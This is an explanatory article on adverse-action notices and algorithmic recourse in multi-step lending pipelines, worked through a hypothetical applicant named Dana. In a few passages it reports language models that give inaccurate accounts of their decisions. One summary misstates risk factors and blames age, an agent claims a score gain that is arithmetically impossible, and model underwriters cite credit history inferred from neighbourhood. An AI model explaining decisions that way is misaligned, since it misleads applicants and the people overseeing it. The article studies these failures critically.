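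Giving a model the correct reasons does not guarantee that it will repeat them. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) examines one case in which a language model received the factors behind a borrower's estimated 94% risk of default and wrote a summary. The summary omitted the largest factor, the size of the loan, which equalled the borrower's annual income. Of the four claims that could be checked, three misstated whether a factor raised or lowered the risk. One of those three blamed the borrower's age, and US law restricts how lenders may use age.

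Numbers in a model's explanation need checking too. Fettke and colleagues give an example from an AI agent that scores suppliers. The agent gave a supplier 4.05 out of 10 and stated that fixing its compliance problems would raise the score to 6.3. But compliance counts for a quarter of the score and the supplier already had 3 out of 10 for it, so a perfect compliance mark would raise the total to only 5.8.

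### Rerunning the step with one fact changed

The practical test is to change the fact given as decisive in the model's explanation and see whether the output changes. *Position* (2026) sets out this approach for written reasoning in general. Because the output can vary between runs, the lender has to run each version many times.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested why a model misread a short piece of code. The code named two values "max" and "min", and the model misstated the possible results in 26 of 30 runs. When the researchers renamed the values "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 runs, so the names had misled the model.

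Suppose Dana's lender adds a language model that reads her bank statements and her employer's letter, then labels her employment "stable" or "unstable" for the underwriter. It answers "unstable" and gives the eight months as its reason. The lender would save the exact instructions, documents and model version, and run each of these files 30 times:

| File | "Unstable" |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 24 of 30 |
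| Eight months in the job changed to 36 | 22 of 30 |
| One late salary payment removed from the bank statements | 3 of 30 |

The late salary payment, which the model's explanation left out, affected the label far more than the stated reason, which had almost no effect. The unchanged runs show how much the label depended on chance. If only 6 of them had come out "unstable", Dana's label would have been partly due to chance, and no fact about her would fully explain it.

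Karvonen and colleagues count a change as having a real effect if it shifts the result by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if the shift is at most 15. In 30 runs with the change and 30 without, chance alone typically moves the difference by up to about 13 points, so a shift between 15 and 50 points needs more runs. A full investigation of 5 to 15 changes cost roughly $1–2. The team also tried three tools that inspect a model's internal activity, but none helped an AI agent predict which changes would matter, so testing each change is currently the better option.

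Each edit must keep the file consistent. If the lender changes "eight months" but leaves the start date in the employer's letter, the file contradicts itself, which may affect the model's output. Like the but-for test, this test misses the causes of an overdetermined result, so the lender should also change facts in pairs. The lender must run these tests while the model is available, because a supplier may withdraw the version that labelled Dana.

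### How an extraction error becomes a reason

Models that read documents make few mistakes per fact, but a file contains so many facts that it can still be likely to include a mistake. Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, had four AI systems write 1,440 investment memos from company filings and checked 77,272 claims in them. The filings contradicted only 1.17% to 1.77% of the claims, depending on the system, yet 37% to 41% of the memos contained at least one such error. If errors fell at random, a memo with 50 claims and an error rate of 1.28% would have about a 47% chance of containing at least one. The observed share is lower because errors cluster in some memos.

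Some of the errors are easy to imagine in a loan file. Models confused related concepts, such as two kinds of cash flow, or took a figure from the wrong row. One system wrongly stated 132 times that a company had not disclosed a figure. In lending, that error would look like a missing document.

Extraction systems make more errors on harder documents. *ExtractBench Pro* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 100 artificial documents designed to be difficult, and the best system got 61 entirely right. Ordinary pay slips should be easier. The researchers work for a company that sells one of the tested tools.

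Suppose Dana's lender stops taking her income from her form and has a language model read it from her pay slip instead. The slip shows $5,000 before deductions and $4,000 after. The lender's rule requires income before deductions, but the model returns $4,000.

| | Correct reading | Misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | $5,000 | $4,000 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 43% | 53.75% |
| Lender score | 57.3 | 53.0 |
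| Result | Referred to an underwriter | Refused under the 43% rule |

Every later explanation now looks sound. The rule trace shows a ratio above 43%, and a replay from the recorded income gives the same refusal. According to the counterfactual, Dana would need to cut her monthly debt payments by $430, to $1,720, although she already meets the limit. The notice would give "debt-to-income ratio" as the reason, which is the factor the pipeline used. The lender does not have to print the 53.75%, so Dana may have no way of noticing the mistake.

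Some checks miss this error. *Information Extraction From Fiscal Documents Using LLMs* (2025) proposes testing whether extracted figures add up to the totals in the document. That would catch a dropped digit but not the error in Dana's case, because her pay slip adds up and the model took a figure from the wrong line. Asking a second model may not help either. *From Prompt to Variable* (2026) reports on 220 company filings in which four models all failed to find a limit set by a loan agreement. Closer reading showed that 16 of those filings did contain a limit, and the models missed it each time because of a rule in the pipeline they shared.

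A better check compares the extracted income with the $5,000 Dana wrote on her form and sends any mismatch to a person. The lender should also store the pay slip and the place on the page where the model found the figure, so the person can see at once that it came from the wrong line.

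## Choosing and wording the reasons

Once Dana's lender knows which step led to her refusal and has checked the facts behind it, the lender has to turn those facts into a few short phrases. Under comment 1 of the CFPB commentary, there is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. If Dana was refused under the 43% rule, the lender must name her debt-to-income ratio. Choosing the reasons is harder if she was refused because of her score, since all four facts behind the score may have counted against her.

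The next examples therefore use the version of the pipeline in which the lender applies its score thresholds first and stops there. Dana has her original figures, and the lender refuses her because her score is 51.1.

### Two permitted ways to rank the factors

Comment 5 leaves the method of selection to the lender but describes two that are acceptable. Both compare the points the applicant earned on each factor with an average. The first uses the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, and the second uses the average for all applicants. The factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average become the reasons.

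Suppose the people who only just pass at Dana's lender have the averages in the third column below, which give a lender score of 61.6. The averages for all applicants give 66.1.

| Factor | Dana | Just passing | Dana's shortfall | All applicants | Dana's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt-to-income ratio | 46% | 36% | 4.0 | 41% | 2.0 |
| Time in the job | 8 months | 14 months | 3.0 | 20 months | 6.0 |
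| Card utilisation | 80% | 60% | 2.0 | 40% | 4.0 |
| Missed payment | 6 months ago | 12 months ago | 1.5 | 18 months ago | 3.0 |
| Total | | | 10.5 | | 15.0 |

The first method puts the debt-to-income ratio at the top and the second puts it last. If the lender gave two reasons, Dana would read "debt-to-income ratio, time in job" under the first method and "time in job, card utilisation" under the second. A list of four reasons would include every fact, but only because Dana's lender uses so few.

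Comment 5 also allows any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either example. Because the two examples can disagree this much, many methods could qualify. For instance, the earlier comparison with a comfortably approved applicant ranked Dana's factors in the same order as the all-applicants method.

### Which comparison group to use

Shanklin and colleagues argue for a comparison close to the pass mark. A notice explains why the lender refused someone instead of approving them, partly to show applicants where they fell short of qualifying. A comparison with a nearly perfect applicant picks out the factors on which Dana is furthest from perfect, even if many approved borrowers are just as far from it.

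Even so, lenders commonly choose comparison values at or near the best possible, according to *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), by Nair, Feng and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo. Their method uses Shapley values to divide the gap between a refused applicant and an approved one. Their example uses a reference applicant with a 1.6% risk of default, although the cut-off for approval is 25%.

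The lender must still decide which applicants near the pass mark to compare a refused person with. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, switching from a random sample of near-passing applicants to those most similar to the refused person changed the leading factor for 32% of refusals. The model's errors had less effect, since replacing the fitted model with the true risk formula changed the leading factor for only about 7%. The lender should fix the comparison group in advance and record it with each notice, because otherwise it could choose the reasons by choosing the group after seeing the results.

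Interactions between factors cause a separate problem. Shanklin and colleagues describe an applicant whose short credit history and high card use together add 4 units of risk, though neither adds any alone. Missed payments add 3 units and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 units equally between credit history and card use, 2 each, so a two-reason notice would name missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the card use would remove all 4 units. If the card use figure were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

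Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this example. But it would miss two factors that each trigger the same penalty, as the but-for test does. Shanklin and colleagues do not propose a rule that handles both cases.

### From factors to reason codes

Lenders usually automate the wording with reason codes, each standing for a fixed phrase such as "length of employment". Someone links every factor in the model to a code in advance. The software then ranks the factors for each refused applicant, looks up the codes for the highest-ranked factors and prints the phrases.

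Models often contain several measures of much the same thing, which can fill a notice with near-duplicate reasons. One of Nair and colleagues' simulated applicants had four accounts at least 30 days late, two in a second, more recent count of late accounts, and a large amount past due. Taken separately, these facts accounted for 31%, 17% and 29% of the gap, and a short credit history for 27%. Three of the top four reasons would have been about late payment, and a two-reason notice would have left out the credit history. When Nair and colleagues grouped the related measures, late payment accounted for 76% and credit history for 30%. The shares add up to more than 100% because other factors counted in the applicant's favour.

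Related inputs are easier to rank as a group, but the group's total does not show which of them the notice should cite. Sudjianto and Burakov group card balance, limit and utilisation because any two of them determine the third, so the notice could refer to a high balance, a low limit or high utilisation. One refused applicant in their simulation owed about twice as much as similar applicants who passed, on about the same limit, which points to utilisation. A lender can rank the groups first, then make this kind of comparison within the leading groups to find the most specific accurate wording.

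Phrases from a standard list may not match the factors the model used. Comment 3 in CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, which contains the sample forms, advises lenders to replace or add entries when their own common reasons are missing. Suppose a lender's checklist has no entry for card utilisation, and an employee ticks the nearest match, "excessive obligations in relation to income". That is a different factor, so Dana might respond by earning more, which would leave her utilisation at 80%.

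Language models can also choose reason codes that their inputs don't support. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) tested language models as underwriters on real mortgage applications. The prompt contained no information about credit, but the models still gave "credit history" as a reason for some denials, inferring credit problems from the applicant's neighbourhood. Software can block this error by rejecting any code whose factor was not among the inputs.

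### Merging codes from several steps

The bureau sends its score of 655 with codes for the key factors, which are card utilisation and then the missed payment. The lender's model has only three inputs. Compared with applicants who just pass, Dana loses 4.0 points on the debt-to-income ratio, 3.5 on the bureau score and 3.0 on time in the job. The lender needs to replace "bureau score" as a reason because it gives her nothing specific to check.

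The simplest option is to replace it with the bureau's codes, so the list becomes debt-to-income ratio, card utilisation, missed payment and time in the job. If the lender gives only three reasons, time in the job is left out, although Dana lost twice as many points for it as for the missed payment. Tracing the 3.5 points back to the bureau's inputs avoids this, because it assigns 2.0 to card utilisation and 1.5 to the missed payment, and both then rank below time in the job.

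A lender that copies the bureau's codes into its reasons can even cite facts that helped the applicant. Suppose another applicant uses 40% of their card limits and missed a payment 16 months ago. Their bureau score is 720, which is 30 points above the average for applicants who just pass and adds 3.0 points to their lender score. The bureau still returns the same two codes, because 720 is below its top score of 780. If the lender refuses this person because of their debts and copies the codes into its reasons, it blames two facts on which they did better than people it approved. The codes belong only in the separate credit score disclosure.

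Reasons from a score and an underwriter have to share one short list, because the guideline of four reasons in comment 7 covers both. In the version where Dana pays off $5,000 of card debt and scores 57.3, she loses 3.0 points on time in the job, 2.8 on the debt-to-income ratio and 1.5 on the missed payment, compared with applicants who just pass. Card utilisation now adds 3.0 points. The underwriter also cites time in the job, so a merged notice would list three reasons, with time in the job appearing once and a note that it counted at both stages.

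### Three versions of Dana's notice

These notices are for the original pipeline, in which the lender refuses Dana under the 43% rule before applying its score thresholds. They omit the standard statement about discrimination that must accompany a denial.

The first is poor:

> We cannot approve your loan. Reasons: you did not reach our qualifying score; income insufficient for amount of credit requested; length of employment.

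The notice omits the debt-to-income ratio, the only factor it had to name. Failure to reach a qualifying score is not an acceptable reason under Regulation B, and Dana's score did not affect the decision. The second reason is a near match from a checklist, but no step in the pipeline compares her income with the size of the loan. Her time in the job lowered her score but did not contribute to the refusal.

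The second is probably lawful:

> We cannot approve your loan. Reason: debt-to-income ratio.

Comment 3 lets the lender leave out how the ratio counted against Dana, so this wording can be enough. But it omits the limit, her own figure and where that figure came from, so she could not spot an error such as the misread pay slip. It also leaves out that she would still have failed the score thresholds.

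The third is good:

> We refused your loan because your monthly debt payments are 46% of your monthly income, and we refuse all applications above 43%. We calculated this from the payments of $2,300 and the income of $5,000 on your form. If either is wrong, please tell us and we will look again. This was the only reason for our decision. However, meeting the 43% limit may not be enough for approval, because we also score applications and refuse those below 55. Yours scored 51.1. The facts that lowered your score most, compared with applicants who just pass, were your debt payments as a share of your income and your eight months in your job.

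The second paragraph separates the score from the reason for the refusal because it is unclear whether the lender may list factors from a step it never applied. The notice still doesn't include the changes that would lead to approval. It reveals two of the lender's limits, which some lenders might want to keep private, but not the formula behind the score.

### Criticism of principal reasons

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, group the two kinds of explanation together because both pick out a few facts and omit the rest. They argue that the usefulness of such explanations depends on assumptions lenders rarely examine.

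One assumption is that a person can change one fact without affecting the others. Suppose Dana's notice lists only "debt-to-income ratio", and she moves to a job that pays $6,400 a month. Her ratio falls to 36%, which satisfies the 43% rule. But her time in the job returns to zero, so her score stays at 51.1 and the lender refuses her again. If she had got the same income through a raise, she would have scored 55.1 and gone to an underwriter. Because the notice omitted time in the job, it didn't warn her that changing jobs would count against her.

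Barocas and colleagues also object to comparing unlike facts, such as income and time in a job, by how widely each varies in a lender's data. With one lender's data, $5,000 of income might be equivalent to a year in a job, and with another's, $10,000. This objection is weaker against the methods in comment 5, because they compare points in the lender's own score. But points do not measure the effort a change would take, which differs from person to person.

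The other assumptions concern the rest of the person's life and the model itself. A change that helps with a loan may harm the person in other ways. The lender may retrain its model before the applicant returns, or a change may help only up to a point. Several outcomes may also be possible, such as approval at a high or a low interest rate, and a lender could choose to explain the one that earns it the most.

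Some of these problems have partial answers. Wachter and colleagues propose that lenders honour a counterfactual as a promise, even if the model has changed. Nair and colleagues argue that a credit model's estimates should always move in the expected direction, so that more missed payments can never lower the estimated risk. In their simulation, the model with this constraint predicted slightly better on new data. Lenders could also offer longer lists or tools for trying out changes, but Barocas and colleagues warn that doing enough of this would reveal the whole model.

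The lender's discretion is harder to remove. To choose the most useful facts, the lender would need to know about the applicant's health, family and plans, and collecting that information would invade the privacy that the explanation is supposed to respect. Without it, the lender has to guess what matters to the applicant. Comment 5 adds to this discretion by also letting the lender choose the comparison.

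Barocas and colleagues do not conclude that counterfactuals should replace principal reasons. Principal reasons justify a decision, while counterfactuals give advice. A counterfactual that lists only what is easy to change could hide that a decision depended mostly on something like race. This is a strong argument for keeping principal reasons in a notice meant partly to expose discrimination, even when the applicant cannot change them.

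### Feature responsiveness scores

*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) addresses the opposite concern, that notices list facts whose improvement would not lead to approval. It scores each fact by the share of possible changes to that fact alone that would get the person approved. In its example, an applicant aged 24 has three loans and no guarantor. The number of loans could fall to two, one or none, and the model would approve the applicant at two or none, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor always leads to approval, so it scores 1. Age scores 0 because nobody can change it.

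They trained models on three public lending datasets and listed up to four reasons for each refused person. On the home-equity data that Chen and colleagues also used, a simple logistic regression model refused 56.1% of people. Of those refused, 41.0% could have gained approval by changing one fact, 36.8% needed to change at least two, and 22.2% could not have gained approval at all. In 77.3% of SHAP explanations and 92.7% of LIME explanations, no listed fact would have been enough for approval if changed alone. Removing facts that nobody can change reduced the SHAP figure only to 70.3%.

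The results varied widely between datasets. With the same kind of model, 46.8% of SHAP explanations on one of the other two datasets contained no responsive fact, compared with 100% on the third. These figures do not show that the reasons were inaccurate, because some people needed to make several changes together, and a fact can be a true reason for a refusal even if the person cannot change it. The lists built from responsiveness scores contained only responsive facts because they were designed to.

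Reasons chosen for responsiveness still need to state a direction and an amount. In a further test by Cheon and colleagues with a more complex model, one applicant who used 99% of their available credit would have gained approval at 66% but not at 55%. Another, who earned $4,100 a month, could have gained approval only by earning at least $581 less. Barocas and colleagues had thought it unrealistic that an actual credit model would learn such a pattern. Cheon and colleagues' models were not in use at a bank, but the example supports Nair and colleagues' case for constraining such models.

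For Dana's original application, time in the job and the missed payment would both score 0, because no change to them would get her past the 43% rule. Her card balance would score about 0.10, because she could reduce it to any amount between $8,000 and nothing, but the lender would approve her only if it fell to about $820 or less. This accounts for the smaller minimum payment that comes with a smaller balance.

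Cheon and colleagues suggest using these scores in place of SHAP and LIME, and withholding explanations from people whose refusal cannot change. A US lender could not legally do either, because it must give every refused applicant the principal reasons, including those the applicant cannot act on. In Dana's case, a list containing only "card balance" would omit the reason she was refused, which was her debt-to-income ratio. The lender could instead give the ratio as its reason and add, under a separate heading, that paying down her cards could get her approved.

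## Finding changes that would get the person through every step

Before Dana's lender can tell her that paying down her cards would get her approved, it has to work out how much she would need to pay and check that this would get her through both steps. But most research on recourse deals with a single model.

### Recourse for one model and for a pipeline

The survey by Karimi and colleagues treats recourse as an optimisation problem, in which the aim is to find the cheapest action that reverses a model's decision. In a pipeline, the application has to pass every step:

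```
choose the action a in A(x) with the lowest cost(a, x)
such that x(a) passes step t, for every t = 1, ..., T
```

Here x stands for the person's current facts, A(x) for the actions open to them, and x(a) for their facts after action a, including any knock-on effects. For Dana, x(a) must include a debt-to-income ratio of at most 43% and a lender score of at least 60.

If the lender searched using only its scoring model and measured cost in dollars, the best answer would be to wait twelve months, which would raise Dana's score to 60.1 without her spending anything. But her ratio would still be 46%, so the lender would refuse her again.

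The survey distinguishes facts a person can change, facts that change only as a result of something else (such as a credit score), and facts nobody can change. "Raise your bureau score to 744" is therefore not an action Dana can take directly.

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure the difficulty of a change. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by how widely that fact varies between people. Ustun and colleagues use a person's percentile in the population, and treat going from the 90th to the 95th as harder than going from the 50th to the 55th. The survey adds that difficulty can depend on direction, since saving $500 is harder than spending it. None of these measures shows whether Dana would find it harder to raise $7,000 or to wait a year, which is a good reason to offer her several options.

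### Dana's options

The income figures below assume a raise, not a new job.

| Change | Debt-to-income | Lender score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income rises to $5,349 | Just under 43% | 52.3 | Refused on the score |
| Income rises to $9,685 | 23.75% | 60.0 | Approved |
| Waits 12 months | 46% | 60.1 | Refused under the 43% rule |
| Pays off $5,000 of card debt | 43% | 57.3 | Goes to an underwriter |
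| Pays off $7,180 of card debt | 41.7% | 60.0 | Approved |
| Income rises to $5,349, waits 6 months | Just under 43% | 56.8 | Goes to an underwriter |
| Income rises to $5,349, waits 11 months | Just under 43% | 60.6 | Approved |
| Pays off $5,000, waits 4 months | 43% | 60.3 | Approved |

Dana would probably make the first change if her notice gave only the ratio and the limit. To get approved through income alone, she would have to earn nearly twice as much.

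Card payments work better because they improve both the bureau score and the ratio, adding 1.24 points to Dana's lender score for every $1,000. A method that changed card utilisation but not the ratio would calculate that she scores 59.1 with no card debt, and would wrongly conclude that paying off her cards could never get her approved.

Each month of waiting adds 0.75 points, 0.5 for the extra time in the job and 0.25 because the missed payment is older. Waiting doesn't change the ratio, so it helps only when combined with a raise or a payment.

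### How often one true reason leaves a person refused

A second refusal like Dana's at 52.3 can happen wherever several rules can each refuse an application. Arunkumar measured the problem in seven rule systems. Three cover US food assistance, public housing and federal student aid, and the other four control what users and programs may do on computer systems. Arunkumar drew 30 refusals with a single reason and 30 with two or more from each system, and had language models explain the 420 cases. All 20 models explained the 210 refusals that had several reasons.

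An explanation passes Arunkumar's main test, "recourse validity", if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the refusal while the person still asks for the same thing. Because of the hitting-set relation, a single reason passes only if it shares a fact with every other reason. In six of the seven systems, no single true reason would have passed in 95% to 100% of refusals with two or more reasons. In the seventh, which controls access to software projects, the reasons share a fact about the person's role, so one change can deal with all of them.

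In the public housing example, a family has net assets above the $100,000 limit and also owns a home it could live in. Either fact bars the family from admission. Gemma-4-12B, a small open model, correctly explained that the assets were too high and cited the right regulation. A family that brought its assets under the limit and reapplied would still be refused because of the home.

Larger models did much better. The table gives the range across models for refusals with two or more reasons, first with a request for a short explanation and then with one added sentence asking for every rule that caused the refusal.

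| Models | Explanations that pass, short request | Explanations that pass, every rule requested |
|---|---|---|
| 11 small open models | 23–70% | 55–91% |
| 4 larger open models | 44–97% | 84–98% |
| 5 frontier models | 92–99% | 96–99% |

The added sentence improved every open model that started below 90%, by 14 to 61 percentage points. It also made explanations longer. The small models cited 4.6 facts on average instead of 3.3, and for most of them a larger share of those facts were irrelevant to the refusal. Asking three of the models to say exactly what the person should change made almost no difference.

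Refusals with four or more independent reasons remained difficult. The frontier models passed on 84% of them on average. The small open models passed on 12%, or 43% when asked for every rule. Arunkumar also computed the reasons from the rules and gave the full list to three of the open models, which then passed 95% of the time on average.

Checking whether an explanation is accurate doesn't reveal the problem. Three language models acting as judges rated 84% to 89% of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness, but those ratings hardly separated the explanations that passed from the rest. Asking the judges whether the application would succeed if the person changed the facts named was far more useful. With that question, the best judge ranked an explanation that passed above one that failed 97% of the time.

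#### Whether the advice itself works

Passing the test shows that some change to the cited facts would work, but the explanation may recommend a different change. Arunkumar therefore ran the changes proposed in the explanations through the rules. When three open models had to say exactly what the person should change, more than 80% of their explanations proposed something usable, but following the proposal led to approval only 17% to 21% of the time. When 13 models wrote directly to the person, 37% to 95% of their explanations passed the looser test, but their advice worked in 8% to 56% of cases, depending on the model.

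Dana's notice could fail in the same way. If it cites only her debt-to-income ratio, it passes the looser test, because the lender would approve her at 23.75%. If it adds that she needs 43% or less, the advice fails, because at 43% she would score 52.3. Citing her card balance also passes the looser test, but paying off $5,000 would only get her application to an underwriter. Citing her time in the job fails even the looser test. A lender that gives advice has to run the exact change it recommends, including the amounts, through every step.

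#### Limits of the study

Arunkumar calculated the shares for the rule systems by listing every possible combination of circumstances and counting each one equally, so they are not rates among real applicants, most of whom might fail only one rule. Arunkumar also simplified the rules by reducing each fact to a few categories and modelling food assistance only for people living alone.

The results for language models depend on another model, which read each explanation and listed the facts it cited. Arunkumar labelled 200 explanations by hand and agreed with that model on 95% of them. Most of the open models ran in a compressed form with their step-by-step reasoning switched off. When Arunkumar reran four of them with more reasoning, their scores rose from 40–77% to 89–99%. The finding about the rules does not depend on any language model.

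### Searching the whole pipeline

Arunkumar recommends building explanations from the decision system itself. A lender that has all the formulas can do this by testing every combination of possible changes. For Dana, it could vary the card balance in $100 increments, a raise from $0 to $1,000 in $50 increments, and a wait from 0 to 24 months. That makes 42,525 combinations, few enough for a computer to run them all through both steps of the decision and list the approved ones that require the least change.

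Trying every combination becomes impractical with more facts, because 20 facts with ten values each have 10²⁰ combinations. The methods in Karimi and colleagues' survey differ in what information they require about the model and in what can be concluded when a search finds no solution.

| Method | How it searches | What it needs | What it means if the search finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enumeration | Tries every combination on a list | The ability to run the system | Nothing on the list works |
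| Integer programming or logic solvers | Turns the formulas and rules into constraints and solves them | The formulas and rules themselves | No allowed change works |
| Gradient search | Adjusts the facts little by little in the direction that raises the score | A smooth model | Little, because the search may have got stuck |
| Heuristics, such as genetic algorithms | Alters candidate profiles and keeps the best | The ability to run the system | Little |

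Gradient search suits pipelines badly, because a fixed rule gives it no direction to follow. Cutting Dana's ratio from 46% to 45% changes nothing in the rule's verdict. Integer programming handles rules well. If only Dana's card balance B can change, her two steps become two constraints:

```
43% rule:        41.2 + 0.0006 B  ≤ 43     so B ≤ $3,000
approval score:  61.02 − 0.00124 B ≥ 60    so B ≤ $822
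```

Both constraints must hold, so she has to bring the balance down to about $820. If her income can change too, the constraints are no longer linear because the ratio divides one unknown by another, so the solver would need to try each income in a list.

The second constraint includes the bureau's formula, so a real lender would need the bureau to rescore altered copies of Dana's file.

### Methods for several steps

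Few methods deal directly with multi-step decisions. Fernández-Loría and colleagues can explain a system that combines several models, using a heuristic search to find sets of inputs that drove its decision. But they look for evidence whose absence would have changed the outcome, and an applicant cannot remove evidence. Bower and colleagues define straight pipelines, in which a person must pass every step, but they give no way to find changes that would achieve this.

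A method for a related problem comes close. Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, considers a lender with several equally accurate models that disagree about individual applicants. The applicant does not know which model the lender will use, so the advice should satisfy all of them within a fixed budget. The algorithm works in rounds:

1. Give every model the same weight.
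2. Find the change within the budget that does best on the weighted mixture of models.
3. Raise the weight of the models that score this change worst.
4. Repeat, so that the search concentrates on the models that are hardest to satisfy.

A lender could use the same procedure for a pipeline by writing each step as a function of the applicant's original facts, with the bureau's formula built into the lender's score. This would be a new use of the method, with the same limits. A change that satisfies every model may not exist, or may exceed the budget. In Jabbari's experiments, larger budgets generally helped, but requiring approval from a more varied set of models could sharply reduce success. The steps of a pipeline are likely to vary more than competing versions of one model.

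A lender that stops at the 43% rule may also lack the credit report that a search of the whole pipeline needs. Galwaduge and Samarabandu (2026), in *Explanations-Driven Active Feature Acquisition for Algorithmic Recourse*, propose choosing which fact to collect next by weighing how much it would add to the explanation against its cost. They also calculate statistical guarantees for advice based on partial information, which a lender could use to decide when the advice is reliable enough to send without buying more data. They tested the method on seven financial and medical datasets, using one model for each.

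### Side effects and the order of actions

The effect of paying down a card depends on where the money comes from. Suppose Dana pays off $5,000 of card debt with a new loan that costs $160 a month. Her minimum card payment falls by $150, but her total debt payments rise to $2,310 and her debt-to-income ratio to 46.2%. Her lender score improves to 56.0 because the bureau's formula is based only on cards, but the lender still refuses her under the 43% rule.

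Predicting effects like these requires a causal model of the person's circumstances. Karimi and colleagues think recommending actions should be the main goal of recourse research, but most methods in their survey look for the nearest approved profile instead, because that requires fewer assumptions. Part of the causal model for Dana is simple accounting, such as the link between her balance and her minimum payment. It is much harder to know whether a second job would lead her to miss another payment.

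Applicants also make assumptions of their own. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives the example of an applicant with $4,000 in a current account who is told that $14,000 would get the loan. The applicant might naturally assume that $20,000 would also work, but with a complex model it might not. In Dana's pipeline, paying off more than $7,180 can never hurt her, but changing jobs in the meantime could, so the advice she gets should say that it assumes she keeps her current job.

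Most people cannot make a large change at once. If Dana reduces her card balance by $500 a month, her score reaches 60 after seven months, but her ratio does not fall to 43% until the tenth. By then her score is 64.8, because her time in the job and the age of the missed payment have increased. She has paid off $5,000, which is $2,180 less than the one-off calculation required. A method that ignores time would overstate how much she has to pay off.

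*Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) builds this kind of path, in stages from the refused profile to an approved one. But people rarely follow a path exactly. In *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds*, Xuan, Sanderson and Chan (2024) model how small deviations accumulate at each stage, and look for plans that still work when carried out imperfectly. If Dana falls $100 short in total on her ten-month plan, her ratio is 43.06% and the lender refuses her, even though her score is well above 60. An eleventh month would give her a margin of $400.

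### When a person makes the decision

Paying off $5,000 gets Dana to an underwriter, but nobody can promise what the underwriter will decide. At a human step, recourse can only offer a probability of approval, so the lender would look for the easiest action that gives at least, say, a 90% chance. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) discusses causal methods that already set a target probability like this, but for a model rather than a reviewer.

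A lender can estimate the chance that an underwriter will approve an applicant from past decisions. Dana's underwriter approved 22 of the 100 earlier applicants with a recent missed payment, so paying off $5,000 gives her roughly a one-in-five chance. Paying $2,180 more, or waiting four months after the first payment, would let her avoid the underwriter. Telling her only that she "would qualify for review" would make approval sound much more likely than it is.

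The estimate is rough, and another underwriter might be more lenient. Chances also fall quickly when several people decide in turn. A job applicant with a 60% chance of passing each of three independent interviews has a 22% chance of passing all three.

### When the lender changes before the person returns

Dana may need most of a year to follow the advice, and the lender could retrain its model or move its thresholds in that time. A $7,180 payment brings her score to 60.0, which leaves no margin. If the lender raised its approval threshold to 61, she would have to pay off nearly all of the $8,000, and at 62 no card payment would be enough by itself.

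Robust recourse is advice chosen to still work under most of the models a lender might plausibly switch to. It usually requires more of the applicant, and Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026) argue in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* that it also leaves people with fewer options. Advice is most likely to keep working in regions of the data where approved applicants greatly outnumber refused ones, and those regions mostly reflect the majority's behaviour. Robust advice therefore pushes everyone towards that behaviour and widens the gaps between groups.

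They propose that the lender share the burden. When it retrains, it can usually choose among several models with almost the same accuracy, and it could pick one that keeps more of its earlier advice valid. To test the idea, they split each of 39 datasets in half to represent two points in time. They trained a model on the first half and generated advice from it. They then trained 100 models on the second half, kept those of similar quality, and measured how much of the advice still worked. Taking past advice into account when choosing the new model kept more of that advice valid without requiring as much of applicants. Each experiment used one model at a time. In Dana's pipeline the lender could also change the 43% limit, and no choice of scoring model would make up for that.

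The lender could also honour its old advice, as Wachter and colleagues propose. It would then carry the risk that its new information about borrowers like Dana is unfavourable.

#### When many people follow the same advice

Advice can stop working even if the lender's model stays the same. Suppose a lender has money for ten loans a month, and the ten people it accepts all score above 60. It tells twenty refused applicants to reach 60, and they all do. If ten applicants as strong as the first ten apply the next month, they get all the loans and the twenty are refused again. *Setting the Right Expectations* (2023) describes a simulation for studying this competition over several rounds.

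In *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, Jabbari (2026) predicts how far the cut-off will move and sets higher targets in advance. The method can also advise some people not to try, because their effort probably wouldn't succeed. On four real and two synthetic datasets, it greatly improved the share of refused applicants who later succeeded, compared with telling everyone to reach the old cut-off. Giving each person a separate target achieved the highest success rates but required more effort from applicants. A single higher target often gave a better balance of success and effort when the lender aimed for a low or moderate success rate. The method assumes that everyone who receives advice follows it. If few do, the higher targets make people do more than they need to.

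Advice can also stop working if the model is retrained after many people have followed it. In an example from König and colleagues, a company screens applicants for a programming job with a model that favours people who have a master's degree or are active on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Anyone can use a tool that makes small automatic updates to a GitHub account every day. If many refused applicants did so, GitHub activity would stop indicating skill, and a retrained model might ignore it. Applicants who earned a master's degree would still benefit, because the degree makes them better programmers.

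They find that standard counterfactual explanations often undermine themselves in this way, and recommend advising people to change only things that cause the outcome the model predicts, which in lending is whether the person repays. Cutting Dana's debts passes this test, since lower payments leave her more money each month. Doubling her card limits would fail it, because she would owe as much as before, even though her utilisation would fall from 80% to 40% and her lender score would rise by 4 points.

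### Refusals that no change can reverse

Some people cannot get approved whatever they do, and Ustun and colleagues point out that this can happen even with simple, transparent models. In Arunkumar's three benefit systems, between 45% and 86% of the combinations refused for two or more reasons had no available remedy once the facts people cannot reasonably change were held fixed.

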